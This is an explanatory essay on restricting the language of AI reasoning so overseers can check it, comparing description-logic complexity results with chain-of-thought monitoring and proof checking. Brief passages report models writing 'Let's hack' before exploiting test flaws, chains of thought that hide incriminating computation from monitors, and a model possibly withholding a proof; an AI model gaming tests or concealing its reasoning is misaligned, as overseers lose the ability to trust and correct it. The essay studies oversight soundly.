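# Restricting the language of AI reasoning so that it can be checked: what is gained and what it costs

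## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that produces text, and the most capable ones write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer a question or act. The people responsible for these models read that reasoning, or have another model read it, to judge whether to trust the result. One proposal for making this easier is to have the model state all or part of its reasoning in a restricted language, one with less *expressive power* (the range of things a language can state or define), so that a person or a simple program could check it.

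Since 1984, designers of description logics, a family of formal languages for defining classes of things, have left out constructs so that a computer can always work out in reasonable time what follows from a set of statements. Whether people overseeing AI should similarly restrict the language of its reasoning depends on how much capability the restriction removes and how much checking it makes possible.

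### The overseer's problem

An overseer often has to judge work that it could not have produced. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) therefore requires any oversight method to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. This requirement gets harder to meet as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues (2025) tried several oversight protocols in four games and found that every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

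Reasoning written in free prose is hard for an overseer to check. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models write 237 step-numbered solutions to 79 hard physics questions, then asked eight models to judge whether each solution contained an error. Without the correct answer, these monitors averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.637, where guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of clean solutions passed. Supplying the correct answer raised the average to 0.796 because the monitors caught more of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The researchers found no evidence of improvement on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they presented a solution's own wrong answer as the certified one, the share of these solutions that monitors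 flagged fell by 66 percentage points, which shows that the monitors were, to a large extent, checking the conclusion rather than the argument.

People had trouble too. In a pilot for the same study, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step went wrong first.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe a false argument that reads well. In the programming language C, a null character marks the end of a piece of text. A model examining C code wrote that null characters inside the text would make the program reserve too little memory for a copy, creating a security hole. This is wrong because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null. A jury of three language models,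 given the code and a reference answer, still accepted the analysis. Among the analyses written by three models, human reviewers found 34 incorrect, and the jury marked only 4 of those as incorrect.

The two studies show that models check free prose badly, at least in physics and code security, but neither tested a restricted language. Such a language might have helped the monitors, or it might only have stopped the other models from solving the problems.

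### Description logics in one example

A description logic builds definitions out of *concepts*, which stand for classes of things, and *roles*, which stand for relations between things. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, write the concept of a parent like this:

`(AND person (SOME child))`

Here `person` is a concept and `child` is a role, and the expression covers everything that is a person and has at least one child. One more condition gives a parent all of whose children are doctors:

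`(AND person (SOME child) (ALL child doctor))`

Most description logics are restricted parts of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some". Brachman and Levesque's language lacks "or" and "not", so it has no way to define "parent who is not a doctor".

Everything that fits the longer definition must also fit the shorter one. Logicians say that the shorter one *subsumes* the longer, and a computer can determine this from the form of the two expressions alone. A concept D subsumes a concept C when, for every possible set of individuals and every way of applying the basic terms to them, everything that fits C also fits D. *Classification* means running this test across a whole collection of definitions and placing each one in a hierarchy, below the most specific definitions that subsume it and above the most general ones it subsumes. In the example, `person`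 is at the top, parent is below it, and parent of doctors is at the bottom.

A program could run the test by looking for each part of the general definition inside the specific one. To compare parent with parent of doctors, it looks for `person` and `(SOME child)`, finds both, and answers yes. Brachman and Levesque work through the case of people whose children are all rich and whose rich children are all doctors. All the children of such people are doctors, but a program that only matches parts finds no clause stating this and answers no. This program is *sound*, meaning that it gives only conclusions that follow, but it is not *complete*, because it misses some of them. Baader, McGuinness and colleagues, in *The Description Logic Handbook*, report that the earliest subsumption programs had this defect, so only their "yes" answers were reliable.

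Two more terms describe questions rather than programs. A type of question is *decidable* if some procedure always halts with the right yes or no. It is *tractable* if, in addition, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the input (for example, as its square, rather than doubling with each added symbol). Two logics in *Combining Proofs for Description Logic and Concrete Domain Reasoning (Technical Report)* (2023) illustrate that a question can be decidable without being tractable. In the smaller one, which has "and" and "some" but no general "not", reasoning takes polynomial time. Adding "not" keeps every question decidable, but the time grows exponentially in the worst case. According to Baader and colleagues, the languages in early description-logic systems turned out to be so expressive that subsumption was undecidable.

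Designers cared about all this because other programs relied on the answers. A system for diagnosis or planning would query its store of definitions while working and act on the reply. If the reply was wrong, or never came, the larger system failed. Completeness mattered because a wrong "no" did as much damage as a wrong "yes". An ordinary theorem prover for first-order logic was unsuitable because it may run forever when the answer is no. So designers restricted the language, and Brachman and Levesque gave them a precise reason to by proving that a single, seemingly harmless construct can make subsumption intractable. But a language weak enough for fast answers may be too weak to define the concepts that an application needs.

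Users of a restricted language can still write down the wrong thing. Suppose someone wants to define a parent all of whose children are doctors and writes `(AND person (ALL child doctor))`, leaving out `(SOME child)`. The expression also covers every childless person, since someone with no children has no child who is not a doctor. The computer will reason correctly from this definition but will reach wrong conclusions about parents. Soundness and completeness do not rule out such a *translation error*, in which a formal statement does not mean what its writer intended.

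### The chain of thought

Overseers of language models now read a very different kind of reasoning. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), choosing each based on all the text so far. Its *chain of thought* is the text it writes for itself before it answers. Older models wrote one when a user asked them to go step by step. Developers now train models to write one through reinforcement learning. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, the training process rewards good answers, and the kinds of chain that tend to lead to good answers become more common. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that this process does not penalise a model for what it writes in the chain.

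*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from the main AI companies, universities and safety organisations, argues that this text gives overseers an unusual opportunity. Its main argument is based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. For each token, information passes through a fixed series of layers, only from earlier layers to later ones. A result that emerges in a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it in again. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. The paper's other argument is that models often write their reasoning down out of habit, even when they do not need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

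The argument from working memory shows that some of the information a model uses on hard tasks is in the text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that all of the information is there, or that a reader will understand it. A chain of thought can look harmless while the incriminating part of the computation happens elsewhere, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning at all. They also think the opportunity to monitor models this way could disappear, because more reinforcement learning might pull the chain away from readable English and new designs might carry long reasoning without any text. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, already expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor in this way.

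Korbak and colleagues warn that training that acts directly on a model's chain of thought, for instance by holding it to a certain style or to valid steps, might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. They allow that such training could also make models reason more safely, and they leave the trade-off open. Restricting the language of a model's private reasoning raises the same trade-off if developers enforce the restriction through training.

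It helps to distinguish three properties of a chain of thought. *Legibility* is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow it. *Faithfulness* is how well it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Monitorability* is how well an overseer can predict or detect what the model does, here mainly from its chain of thought. It depends on the overseer as well as the model. Li and colleagues argue that evidence for faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa. Legibility guarantees neither faithfulness nor monitorability. The mistaken analysis of C text was easy to follow, which may be part of why the jury believed it.

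### Where a restriction can go

"Restrict the language" can mean at least four things, and an argument for one of them may be no argument for another.

A developer can restrict the *private reasoning*, for example by training a model to write its chain of thought only in short English sentences that each cite the earlier sentences they depend on.

A developer can leave the chain of thought unrestricted and restrict only the *submitted argument*, requiring the model to provide a formal proof with its answer. Such a proof is a *certificate*, a record that lets a simple program confirm the answer. The small, trusted program that accepts or rejects the certificate is a *checker*. A *solver* is a program that searches for the answer itself, as a description-logic system does when it classifies definitions. Pairing a certificate with a checker comes from older computer science research on how a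 powerful but untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier that the result of a hard computation is correct. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) applies that research to AI. An alternative to formal proof is the protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), under which a user accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through.

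Restricting the *output format* is a more modest goal. Yeadon and colleagues required their monitors to reply with three fields: whether the solution had an error, the number of the first faulty step, and a degree of confidence. Software can enforce such a format by *constrained decoding*, which at each step of generation blocks the tokens that would break a given grammar. The format guarantees that another program can read the reply, but not that the reply names the right step.

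Finally, an overseer can restrict the language of the *rules for actions*. A company might use a small policy language to write a rule that an agent may read customer records but may not send them outside the company. A program would then check each action against the rule before allowing it. The model's reasoning would remain unrestricted, however obscure it is.

### Costs and gains

The most obvious drawback of a restriction is that a model can fail tasks under it that it completes in free prose. A restriction can also make some things impossible to express, such as a parent who is not a doctor. It can require extra computation too. OpenAI found that a smaller model given more time to reason could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor, and called the extra computation a "monitorability tax". Workarounds are the easiest drawback to overlook. Baader and colleagues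 note that many description-logic systems let other programs alter the stored knowledge in arbitrary ways. When a system allows this, the restriction may still look intact on paper while the important work happens outside it.

The gain is the errors that an overseer catches and would otherwise have missed, minus the good work that the same check wrongly rejects. The subtraction matters because monitors can be misled into rejecting sound work. When Yeadon and colleagues gave their monitors a false reference answer, the monitors flagged far more of the sound solutions and usually identified an intermediate step as the error.

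The other gain is in *auditability*, which is how far an outsider can establish, after the fact, why a system reached a result and whether the reason was valid. If an argument is formal, a checker can settle conclusively whether its conclusion follows from its stated premises, whereas the physics annotators, reading prose, often could not agree on where an argument first failed. An auditor can sometimes determine just as definitely whether an action complied with a written rule. But even a valid proof may not explain why the model gave that answer and not another, since the proof may have played no part in producing it. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Knowing why a model acted matters much more for investigating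 an incident than for blocking a bad action.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A complexity proof covers every possible program, including those nobody has written yet, which no experiment can do. But it usually concerns the worst case, and Baader and colleagues record the objection that worst cases may be a poor guide to how a system performs in ordinary use. It also measures how much work a machine must do, not whether a person can follow the result. The history of description-logic systems provides some of the missing evidence, since it shows what people did once they had to work with a restricted language. It is weaker evidence about causes, because the systems differed in much besides their languages.

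Researchers can isolate the effect of a restriction by giving the same language model the same problems with and without it and comparing the scores. The result holds for that model and that way of imposing the restriction, and a newer model may do better or worse. A score for correct answers also doesn't measure whether anyone caught more errors, which matters just as much.

Studies of monitoring do address that half, but a monitor's success means little without a baseline. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly picked out the cases in which a misleading hint had changed a model's answer. A simple rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the test detected no benefit from the chain of thought.

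Formal proofs in mathematics and software can show that free search and strict checking work together at scale, in fields where people already know how to state precisely what they want. Much of what overseers worry about doesn't yet have a precise statement. Rules for agents raise the same difficulty in practice, because someone has to write the rules, and a record of perfect compliance is only as good as the rules themselves.

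## What complexity theory proves about restricted languages

Brachman and Levesque compared two description languages that differ by a single construct, and proved that this construct can make subsumption intractable. Other researchers have since worked out the computational complexity of dozens of languages. The results are hard to predict, so it is risky to design a restricted language for AI reasoning by intuition.

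### Two languages, one construct apart

The larger language is called FL, and its whole grammar fits in a few lines:

```
concept ::= atom
          | (AND concept ... concept)
          | (ALL role concept)
          | (SOME role)

role    ::= atom
          | (RESTR role concept)
```

An atom is a basic term, such as `person` or `child`. The new construct here is `RESTR`, which narrows a role to the individuals that fit some concept. `(RESTR child male)` is the relation "son". A person with at least one child, whose sons are all lawyers and whose daughters are all doctors, comes out like this:

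`(AND person (SOME child) (ALL (RESTR child male) lawyer) (ALL (RESTR child female) doctor))`

The smaller language, FL⁻, is FL without `RESTR`. Its users can still introduce a basic role called `son`, but nothing connects it to `child`, so a computer cannot infer that a person with a son has a child.

Suppose someone wants to know whether the first of these FL⁻ descriptions subsumes the second:

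`(AND person (ALL child (AND doctor rich)))`

`(AND (AND person (ALL child doctor)) (SOME child) (ALL child (AND rich tall)))`

Brachman and Levesque's program begins by removing any `AND` that sits directly inside another `AND`. It then merges all the `ALL` conditions on the same role. After these two steps the longer description reads:

`(AND person (SOME child) (ALL child (AND doctor rich tall)))`

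The program then looks in the specific description for a match for each part of the general one. It finds `person`. For the condition on children, it finds the merged condition and runs the same procedure on its contents to check whether "rich doctor" subsumes "rich tall doctor". Both `doctor` and `rich` are there, so the answer is yes. Without the merging step, the program would have looked for "rich doctor" in two separate conditions, found it in neither, and wrongly answered no.

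Removing the nested `AND`s takes one pass through the text. Merging and matching may each take one pass for every part of a description. If the descriptions have length n, this is at most about n passes over n symbols, so the time grows as n², and doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

The program is also complete, which Brachman and Levesque prove by showing how to construct, for every "no", a tiny imaginary world containing something that fits the specific description but not the general one. If we swap the two descriptions in the example, the program looks for `(SOME child)` in the shorter one, doesn't find it and answers no. The counterexample is again a childless person.

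### How "or" gets back in

Since FL has no "or" and no "not", one might expect a slightly cleverer matching program to handle it. It can't, and the easiest way to see why is a proof by Diego Calvanese that Baader and colleagues include in their Handbook. Consider this description:

`(AND (ALL (RESTR friend (SOME pet)) happy) (ALL (RESTR friend (ALL pet cat)) happy))`

The description covers anyone whose friends with pets are all happy and whose friends with only cats for pets are all happy. All of that person's friends must then be happy, because each friend either has a pet or has none, and a friend with no pets trivially has only cats. So `(ALL friend happy)` subsumes the description, although no part of the description matches it. A program has to check the cases to establish this.

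The example works because two `RESTR` conditions with the same conclusion act like an "or", so any friend who fits either condition is happy. Everyone fits at least one of `(SOME pet)` and `(ALL pet cat)`, just as either "p" or "not p" is always true. FL therefore contains enough of "or" and "not" to encode formulas of propositional logic, the logic of true-or-false statements joined by "and", "or" and "not".

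The encoding starts from a formula that lists alternatives, each of which joins three basic statements or their negations with "and". Each basic statement p gets its own role, so that `(ALL p A)` stands for p and `(SOME p)` stands for "not p". For each alternative, an `AND` joins the three concepts, and the result goes into a condition of the form `(ALL (RESTR r ...) A)`. A final `AND` joins all the conditions. The concept `(ALL r A)` subsumes the combined concept exactly when the formula is a *tautology*, meaning that it is true whichever of its basic statements are true.

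The argument about friends and pets proves one half: if the alternatives cover every possibility, then every r falls under one of them and must be an A. For the other half, suppose some combination of truth values makes all the alternatives false. Let x be an individual with a single r, called y. Let y have a p for exactly those statements p that are false under that combination, and let nothing be an A. Then y fits none of the alternatives, so x satisfies every condition. But y is not an A, so the subsumption fails.

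Writing out the encoding takes little time, so a fast program for subsumption in FL would also be a fast program for recognising tautologies. A formula with 30 basic statements has more than a billion combinations of truth values, and each further statement doubles the number. Recognising tautologies is *co-NP-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems in co-NP, the class of problems for which every "no" has a short counterexample that a program can check quickly. If P differs from NP, as computer scientists strongly believe, no program solves such a problem in polynomial time. Brachman and Levesque used a different encoding, based on whether one formula implies another, but drew the same conclusion. They called the jump from FL⁻ to FL a "computational cliff".

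They also slightly underestimated how hard subsumption in FL is. Their paper states that the problem is co-NP-complete, which would make it no harder than recognising tautologies. A year later, in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) claimed only that it is co-NP-hard, meaning at least that hard. The weaker claim holds. Baader and colleagues now list the problem as PSpace-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Researchers believe that such problems are harder than anything in co-NP, though again these results do not prove it.

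The extra difficulty comes from another use of `RESTR`. The concept `(SOME (RESTR child doctor))` means "at least one child who is a doctor", which FL⁻ cannot express. A short description that nests conditions like this one inside `ALL` conditions can require exponentially many individuals within a single case. The program may then have to check exponentially many cases, each with exponentially many individuals.

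Levesque and Brachman explain intuitively why "or" makes reasoning so much harder. They argue that first-order logic is powerful mostly because it lets a writer leave things unsaid. A university database lists every course with its department, so a program can find the number of computer science courses by counting. Once someone can write that a course belongs to mathematics or history, without specifying which, counting no longer works and the program must reason by cases. They add that writing in English doesn't help, because in any language at least as expressive as first-order logic, no procedure can always determine whether a statement follows from the text.

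This also applies to a model's chain of thought. No program can reliably work out everything that a page of free English implies, but it may be much easier for an overseer to check only whether each written step follows from the ones before it.

### Harmless constructs, harmful combinations

After the experience with `RESTR`, one might want to ban anything that looks powerful. Brachman and Levesque warn against that as well. They considered an operator `AT-LEAST`, which generalises `SOME` to any number, and an operator `ROLE-CHAIN`, which strings roles together. With both, one can define a person who has at least two grandchildren:

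`(AND person (AT-LEAST (ROLE-CHAIN child child) 2))`

They report that adding both operators to FL⁻ leaves subsumption tractable, even though this looks like a much bigger step than the one from `child` to `son`. They give no proof and cite only a paper in preparation. The Handbook supports part of the claim. It lists polynomial-time results for number restrictions and for role chains separately, but none for the two together.

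Constructs that keep reasoning tractable separately can make it intractable together. In *Computational Complexity of Terminological Reasoning in BACK* (1988), Nebel studied a system developed in Berlin whose language extended FL⁻ with `AT-LEAST`, `AT-MOST` and a way of combining two roles into one. Subsumption is co-NP-hard with all three, although according to Nebel it stays tractable with only the number operators or only role combination.

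For example, suppose a committee must include someone who owns at most two pets, someone who owns a cat and a dog, and someone who owns a parrot. One person can meet any two of these requirements but not all three, so the committee needs at least two members. With dozens of requirements that clash in various combinations, finding the smallest committee becomes hard. Nebel proved this by encoding a known hard problem, which asks whether a set can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains the whole of any listed group.

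The result also applied to KANDOR, a system whose designers had kept its language small. Peter Patel-Schneider, KANDOR's author, had conjectured that its subsumption program was both complete and tractable. Nebel showed that it could not be both, and found that KANDOR gave wrong answers on concepts like the ones in the proof.

Subsumption is even harder in KL-ONE, the system from which description logics descend. KL-ONE had a construct called a *role-value map*, which compares where two chains of roles lead. Baader and colleagues give the example of people who know all their children's friends, where the chain from a person to a child to a friend must lead only to people that person knows. In 1988, Schmidt-Schauß proved in *Subsumption in KL-ONE is Undecidable* that no program can always decide subsumption in a language with this construct, even if the construct allows only equality between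 chains.

The proof treats each role as a letter and each chain of roles as a word. A role-value map that requires two chains to lead to the same individuals acts as a rule for replacing one word with another. Deciding subsumption can then require deciding whether a given set of rules turns one word into another. This is the word problem for groups, a question from algebra, and mathematicians had already proved in the 1950s that no procedure solves it in every case. The result does not depend on whether P equals NP, and a faster computer would not help.

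Schmidt-Schauß was surprised because subsumption was known to be decidable in a very similar language. In that language every role is functional, meaning that each individual has at most one filler for it, as with "mother". Dropping this requirement takes subsumption from co-NP-complete to undecidable. *Undecidability of Subsumption in NIKL* (1989) showed that subsumption is also undecidable in KL-ONE's successor, as Baader and colleagues record.

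### Why "some" can be cheaper than "all"

All these results concern two descriptions taken on their own. People who build a large collection of definitions usually also want to state *general axioms*, which are statements that everything fitting one description also fits another. An example is "Every person has a parent who is a person." Such an axiom applies to every individual, including those that other axioms require to exist.

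The standard reference point is ALC, a language with "and", "or", "not", "all", and a form of "some" that can specify what kind of individual must exist. *Attributive concept descriptions with complements* (Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka, 1991) introduced it. Subsumption in ALC is PSpace-complete without axioms. General axioms make it *ExpTime-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve in exponential time. No polynomial-time program can solve these problems, and the proof doesn't depend on whether P differs from NP.

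EL and FL₀ are small fragments of ALC. EL keeps only "and" and "some", while FL₀ keeps only "and" and "all". With general axioms, reasoning in EL still takes polynomial time, but reasoning in FL₀ becomes ExpTime-complete, as hard as in the whole of ALC, even though the two languages look about equally weak and both are tractable without axioms.

The axiom about parents shows why EL fares so well. A program can't list a person, the person's parent, the parent's parent and so on for ever, but in EL it doesn't have to. What follows about an individual in EL depends only on the individuals its roles lead to, not on those whose roles lead to it. The same conclusions therefore hold for every ancestor in the chain, so the program keeps a single representative of `person` for all of them and makes it its own parent.

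In general, the program needs one representative for each description in the text. It applies the axioms repeatedly, adding facts of the form "every A is a B" and "every A has an r that is a B", until it finds no new ones. With n descriptions and m roles, there are at most n² facts of the first form and mn² of the second, so the program must stop after a polynomial number of additions.

With "all", inference runs in the opposite direction, from parent to child. Suppose that all children of doctors are rich and all children of pianists are musical. Then a child of someone who is both a doctor and a pianist is rich and musical. The program may therefore need a representative for every combination of descriptions, rather than one per description, and n descriptions have 2ⁿ combinations.

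FL₀ doesn't escape this, because its axioms can require people to have children even without "some". For example, the axiom that anyone whose children are all unlucky is unlucky implies that anyone who is *not* unlucky has a child who is not unlucky. To test whether every doctor is unlucky, a program has to look for a doctor who isn't, then for a child of that doctor who isn't, and so on down the generations. With a few more axioms, individuals in FL₀ can even stand for binary numbers, and a role can subtract one from another. Removing "or", "not" and "some" from ALC to make it faster would gain nothing in the worst case.

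EL also allows a restricted form of the construct that made subsumption undecidable in KL-ONE. An axiom may state that a chain of roles implies a *single* role. For example, if something is located in a region, and that region is part of a larger one, then the thing is located in the larger region. Subsumption remains polynomial with such axioms, but it becomes undecidable even in EL if both sides of an axiom may be chains.

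These findings shaped OWL 2, the language that the World Wide Web Consortium standardised in 2009 for publishing definitions and data on the web. Its full logic is decidable, but reasoning in it can take an enormous amount of computation in the worst case. The standard therefore also defines three smaller languages, called profiles, for different kinds of work. OWL 2 EL is for large collections of definitions, and the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT uses a language of this type. OWL 2 QL is for questions about large databases, and OWL 2 RL is for systems that run on if-then rules.

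| Language | Deciding subsumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BACK and KANDOR (1988) | co-NP-hard | Nebel showed that finding the fewest individuals that can fill a role is a hard puzzle. |
| KL-ONE (1988) | undecidable | Schmidt-Schauß encoded the word problem for groups with role-value maps. |
| NIKL (1989) | undecidable | It has role-value maps too, alongside inverse roles and other constructs. |
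| ALC without axioms | PSpace-complete | "Or" multiplies the cases, and nesting "some" and "all" multiplies the individuals in each. |
| ALC with general axioms | ExpTime-complete | Axioms apply to every individual, so a short text can describe an exponentially large structure. |
| FL₀ with general axioms | ExpTime-complete | Axioms bring back the effect of "some". |
| EL with general axioms | polynomial | One representative for each description is enough. |
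| OWL 2 in full | decidable, in at least doubly exponential time | It combines "not", counting, inverse roles and role chains. |
| OWL 2 EL | polynomial | It extends EL but leaves out "all", "or", counting and inverse roles. |
| OWL 2 QL | polynomial | A program can rewrite a question about the data as an ordinary database query. |
| OWL 2 RL | polynomial | No statement can require an unnamed individual to exist, so simple rules suffice. |

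### The same power at a different price

More expressive languages don't always require more computation, but showing this needs a definition of expressive power. *A Formal Definition for the Expressive Power of Knowledge Representation Languages* (Baader, 1990) gives one. A language can express a set of definitions if some set of definitions written in that language has the same models, where a model is a possible world in which all the definitions hold. The second set may use extra terms, which don't count when comparing models. Two languages have the same expressive power if each can express everything in the other.

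Baader then compares two versions of a language with only "and" and "all". The first requires writers to spell out every definition in basic terms. The second lets them use terms defined elsewhere, as long as the definitions aren't circular. Both have the same expressive power, because replacing a term with its definition doesn't change the meaning. But subsumption takes quadratic time in the first version and is co-NP-complete in the second.

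The explanation is the length of the text. Consider a series of definitions like this:

`D1 = (AND (ALL r D0) (ALL s D0))`

`D2 = (AND (ALL r D1) (ALL s D1))`

Each line mentions the previous term twice, so after 30 short lines, the fully expanded definition of `D30` contains `D0` more than a billion times. A program whose running time is quadratic in the length of the expanded text is of little use. Complexity results measure running time against the length of the input, so banning shorthand can make an intractable language tractable without reducing the actual work. Someone restricting a language to help human readers would have a particular reason to keep the shorthand, since few people would want to read the expanded version.

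The definition also makes it possible to prove that a restriction removes nothing. Suppose a language lacks "not" but can count the fillers of roles. A writer can invent a role r and use "has at least one r" for "cat" and "has at most zero r" for "not a cat". Baader proves that in such a language this trick completely replaces "not" for basic terms. A rule that two concepts have no members in common cannot replace it, because such a rule ensures that nothing is both a cat and a dog, but not that everything is one or the other.

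### Weakening what counts as following

A designer who wants to keep every construct in the language can instead accept fewer conclusions. *A Four-Valued Semantics for Frame-Based Description Languages* (Patel-Schneider, 1986) takes this approach for a language considerably richer than FL. It gives each concept one set of individuals known to fit it and another set known not to fit it. An individual may belong to one set, to neither, or, if the information is inconsistent, to both. In ordinary logic, every individual either fits a concept or doesn't.

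Concept D now subsumes concept C if everything known to fit C is also known to fit D, and everything known not to fit D is also known not to fit C. Every subsumption in this sense also holds in the ordinary sense, so the answers remain sound. Patel-Schneider gives a program that finds all such subsumptions in quadratic time and reports that adding "or", "not" and chains of roles would cause no problems.

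The four-valued reading loses some very simple inferences. Suppose all of a person's friends are doctors, and all of their doctor friends have a speciality. Ordinarily it follows that all their friends have a speciality. Under the four-valued reading it doesn't, because a friend might be both known to be a doctor and known not to be one, which blocks the step from "doctor" to "has a speciality". The inference in the earlier example, about people whose children are all rich and whose rich children are all doctors, fails for the same reason. Number restrictions also remain hard under this reading.

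Unlike an ordinary incomplete program, this approach comes with a precise account of what it misses. Levesque and Brachman had rejected simply stopping a theorem prover after a fixed time, because its users would be certain to get an answer but would not clearly know what it meant. Patel-Schneider's users can at least consult a definition. Nebel was unconvinced that this was worth it. A program that is designed to follow the ordinary meaning and occasionally misses an obscure conclusion may serve people better than one that reliably misses obvious ones, at least in applications such as generating text, where a missed conclusion does little harm. The opposite could easily be true for an overseer, because if a program fails to infer that a plan implies something harmful, it matters a good deal whether anyone could have known in advance that it would fail.

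### What worst cases leave open

Patel-Schneider thought that the worst cases behind the FL result were unlikely to turn up in real collections of definitions, and programs for much harder languages later proved fast on many realistic collections. Levesque and Brachman knew about this objection. They replied that a mathematician using a computer to settle an open problem can tolerate a program that sometimes runs for months, but a robot that must detect whether it is raining before it can act can't wait that long. Such a program might do well on average, but nobody could define an average question, and Levesque and Brachman did not think that responsible computer scientists should supply a service whose only guarantee was that it would probably work.

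The reply is strong when other software depends on every answer arriving in time, but much weaker when an overseer can set a time limit and treat a missing answer as a refusal. A hard case then results in a delay or the rejection of good work, and the theorems do not establish how often that will happen.

Complexity results also don't show whether the statements in a language are true. Levesque and Brachman illustrated what a knowledge-based system is with a tiny program containing three facts: snow is white, grass is green and the sky is yellow. The program's language is about as restricted as a language can be, and the program answers every question immediately, but it wrongly prints "It's yellow" when asked about the sky.

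## Checking an argument compared with deciding a question

The complexity results for description logics concern programs that must find the answer themselves. A language model can supply an argument with its answer, so its overseer only has to check that argument. If checking is easy even in languages where no program can always find the answer, the main reason for restricting description logics does not apply to AI reasoning.

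The objection is correct, since a program can quickly check a proof in full first-order logic. But fast checking helps much less when the question is whether something can ever happen, or when the shortest proof is enormous.

### Nine lines that a program can check

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable. Logicians had wanted such a procedure because a failed search for a proof does not show that none exists. The mathematician may have missed it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* explains.

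A finished proof is much easier to deal with. Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, describe a derivation as a finite sequence of lines, each of which is either a hypothesis or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference. Here is one in first-order logic, with English in place of symbols:

1. For every request x, if x is approved, then somebody signed x. (Premise)
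2. For every person y and request x, if y signed x, then y read x. (Premise)
3. Request 7 is approved. (Premise)
4. If request 7 is approved, then somebody signed request 7. (Universal instantiation, from 1)
5. Somebody signed request 7. (Modus ponens, from 3 and 4)
6. A signed request 7, where A is a new name for that person. (Existential instantiation, from 5)
7. If A signed request 7, then A read request 7. (Universal instantiation, from 2)
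8. A read request 7. (Modus ponens, from 6 and 7)
9. Somebody read request 7. (Existential generalisation, from 8)

To check line 5, a program looks up lines 3 and 4. It confirms that line 4 has the form "if P, then Q", that line 3 is P and that line 5 is Q. It can do this without any information about what a signature is. For line 6, it also confirms that the name A has not appeared before. Suppose the premises mentioned a manager called Maria and the model wrote "Maria signed request 7" as line 6. The program would reject that line because line 5 doesn't identify who signed, though a hurried reader might miss the error.

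Even a crude checker that rereads the whole proof for every line takes time that grows only roughly as the square of the proof's length. Cook and Reckhow note that proofs can be checked in polynomial time in any reasonable logical theory, such as the set theory in which mathematicians can formalise most of their work. A checker can also handle proofs about subsumption in KL-ONE, although the problem is undecidable, because KL-ONE's constructs translate into first-order logic.

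Max Newman, Turing's mentor, thought that formal logic was about "finding proofs which can be checked on a machine". Turing replied that he saw no essential difference between a machine that checks proofs and one that finds them. Someone can use a checker to find proofs by giving it every possible text, shortest first. This search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but otherwise it will never end.

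### When no proof arrives

If a statement doesn't follow from the premises, a search through every possible text for a proof of it never ends, and nobody watching can tell whether the next text will be a proof. So in an undecidable language, an auditor can't conclude from the lack of a proof that the statement doesn't follow. If the prover is an AI model, it may also have found a proof and withheld it.

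A model might be asked whether any request can be approved without a signature. If the answer is yes, the model can show it with a sequence of steps that ends in an unsigned approval, and anyone can replay the steps to check it. Evidence that the answer is no has to cover every possible sequence.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied a question of this kind, namely whether an unreliable user of a computer system could ever acquire a given right. They represent the system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file, and each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own". Commands test for certain rights and then change the table. For example, the owner of a file can give somebody else the right to read it. Commands can also create and delete users and files.

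Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a right can leak. The commands can imitate any computation, and one can arrange them so that the right leaks exactly when the computation reaches its final state.

This result still applies when an overseer asks the model for a certificate. Suppose that every safe system had a proof of its safety in some fixed, reliable proof system. A program could then alternate between trying the next sequence of commands and checking the next possible proof. It would eventually find either a leak or a proof of safety, so it would always answer the question, which is impossible. Whatever reliable proof system the overseer chooses, some safe systems therefore have no proof of safety in it, and even a more capable model could not provide one.

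Restricting the commands can make the question decidable again. Harrison and colleagues give an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table, but admit that such systems are "not terribly realistic". Their simplest example does not qualify, because creating a file both adds a column and records the creator as the owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected a mistake in the analysis of how hard the problem is for these systems. A less artificial restriction may work better. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in 1976 whose security a program can decide in time linear in the system's size.

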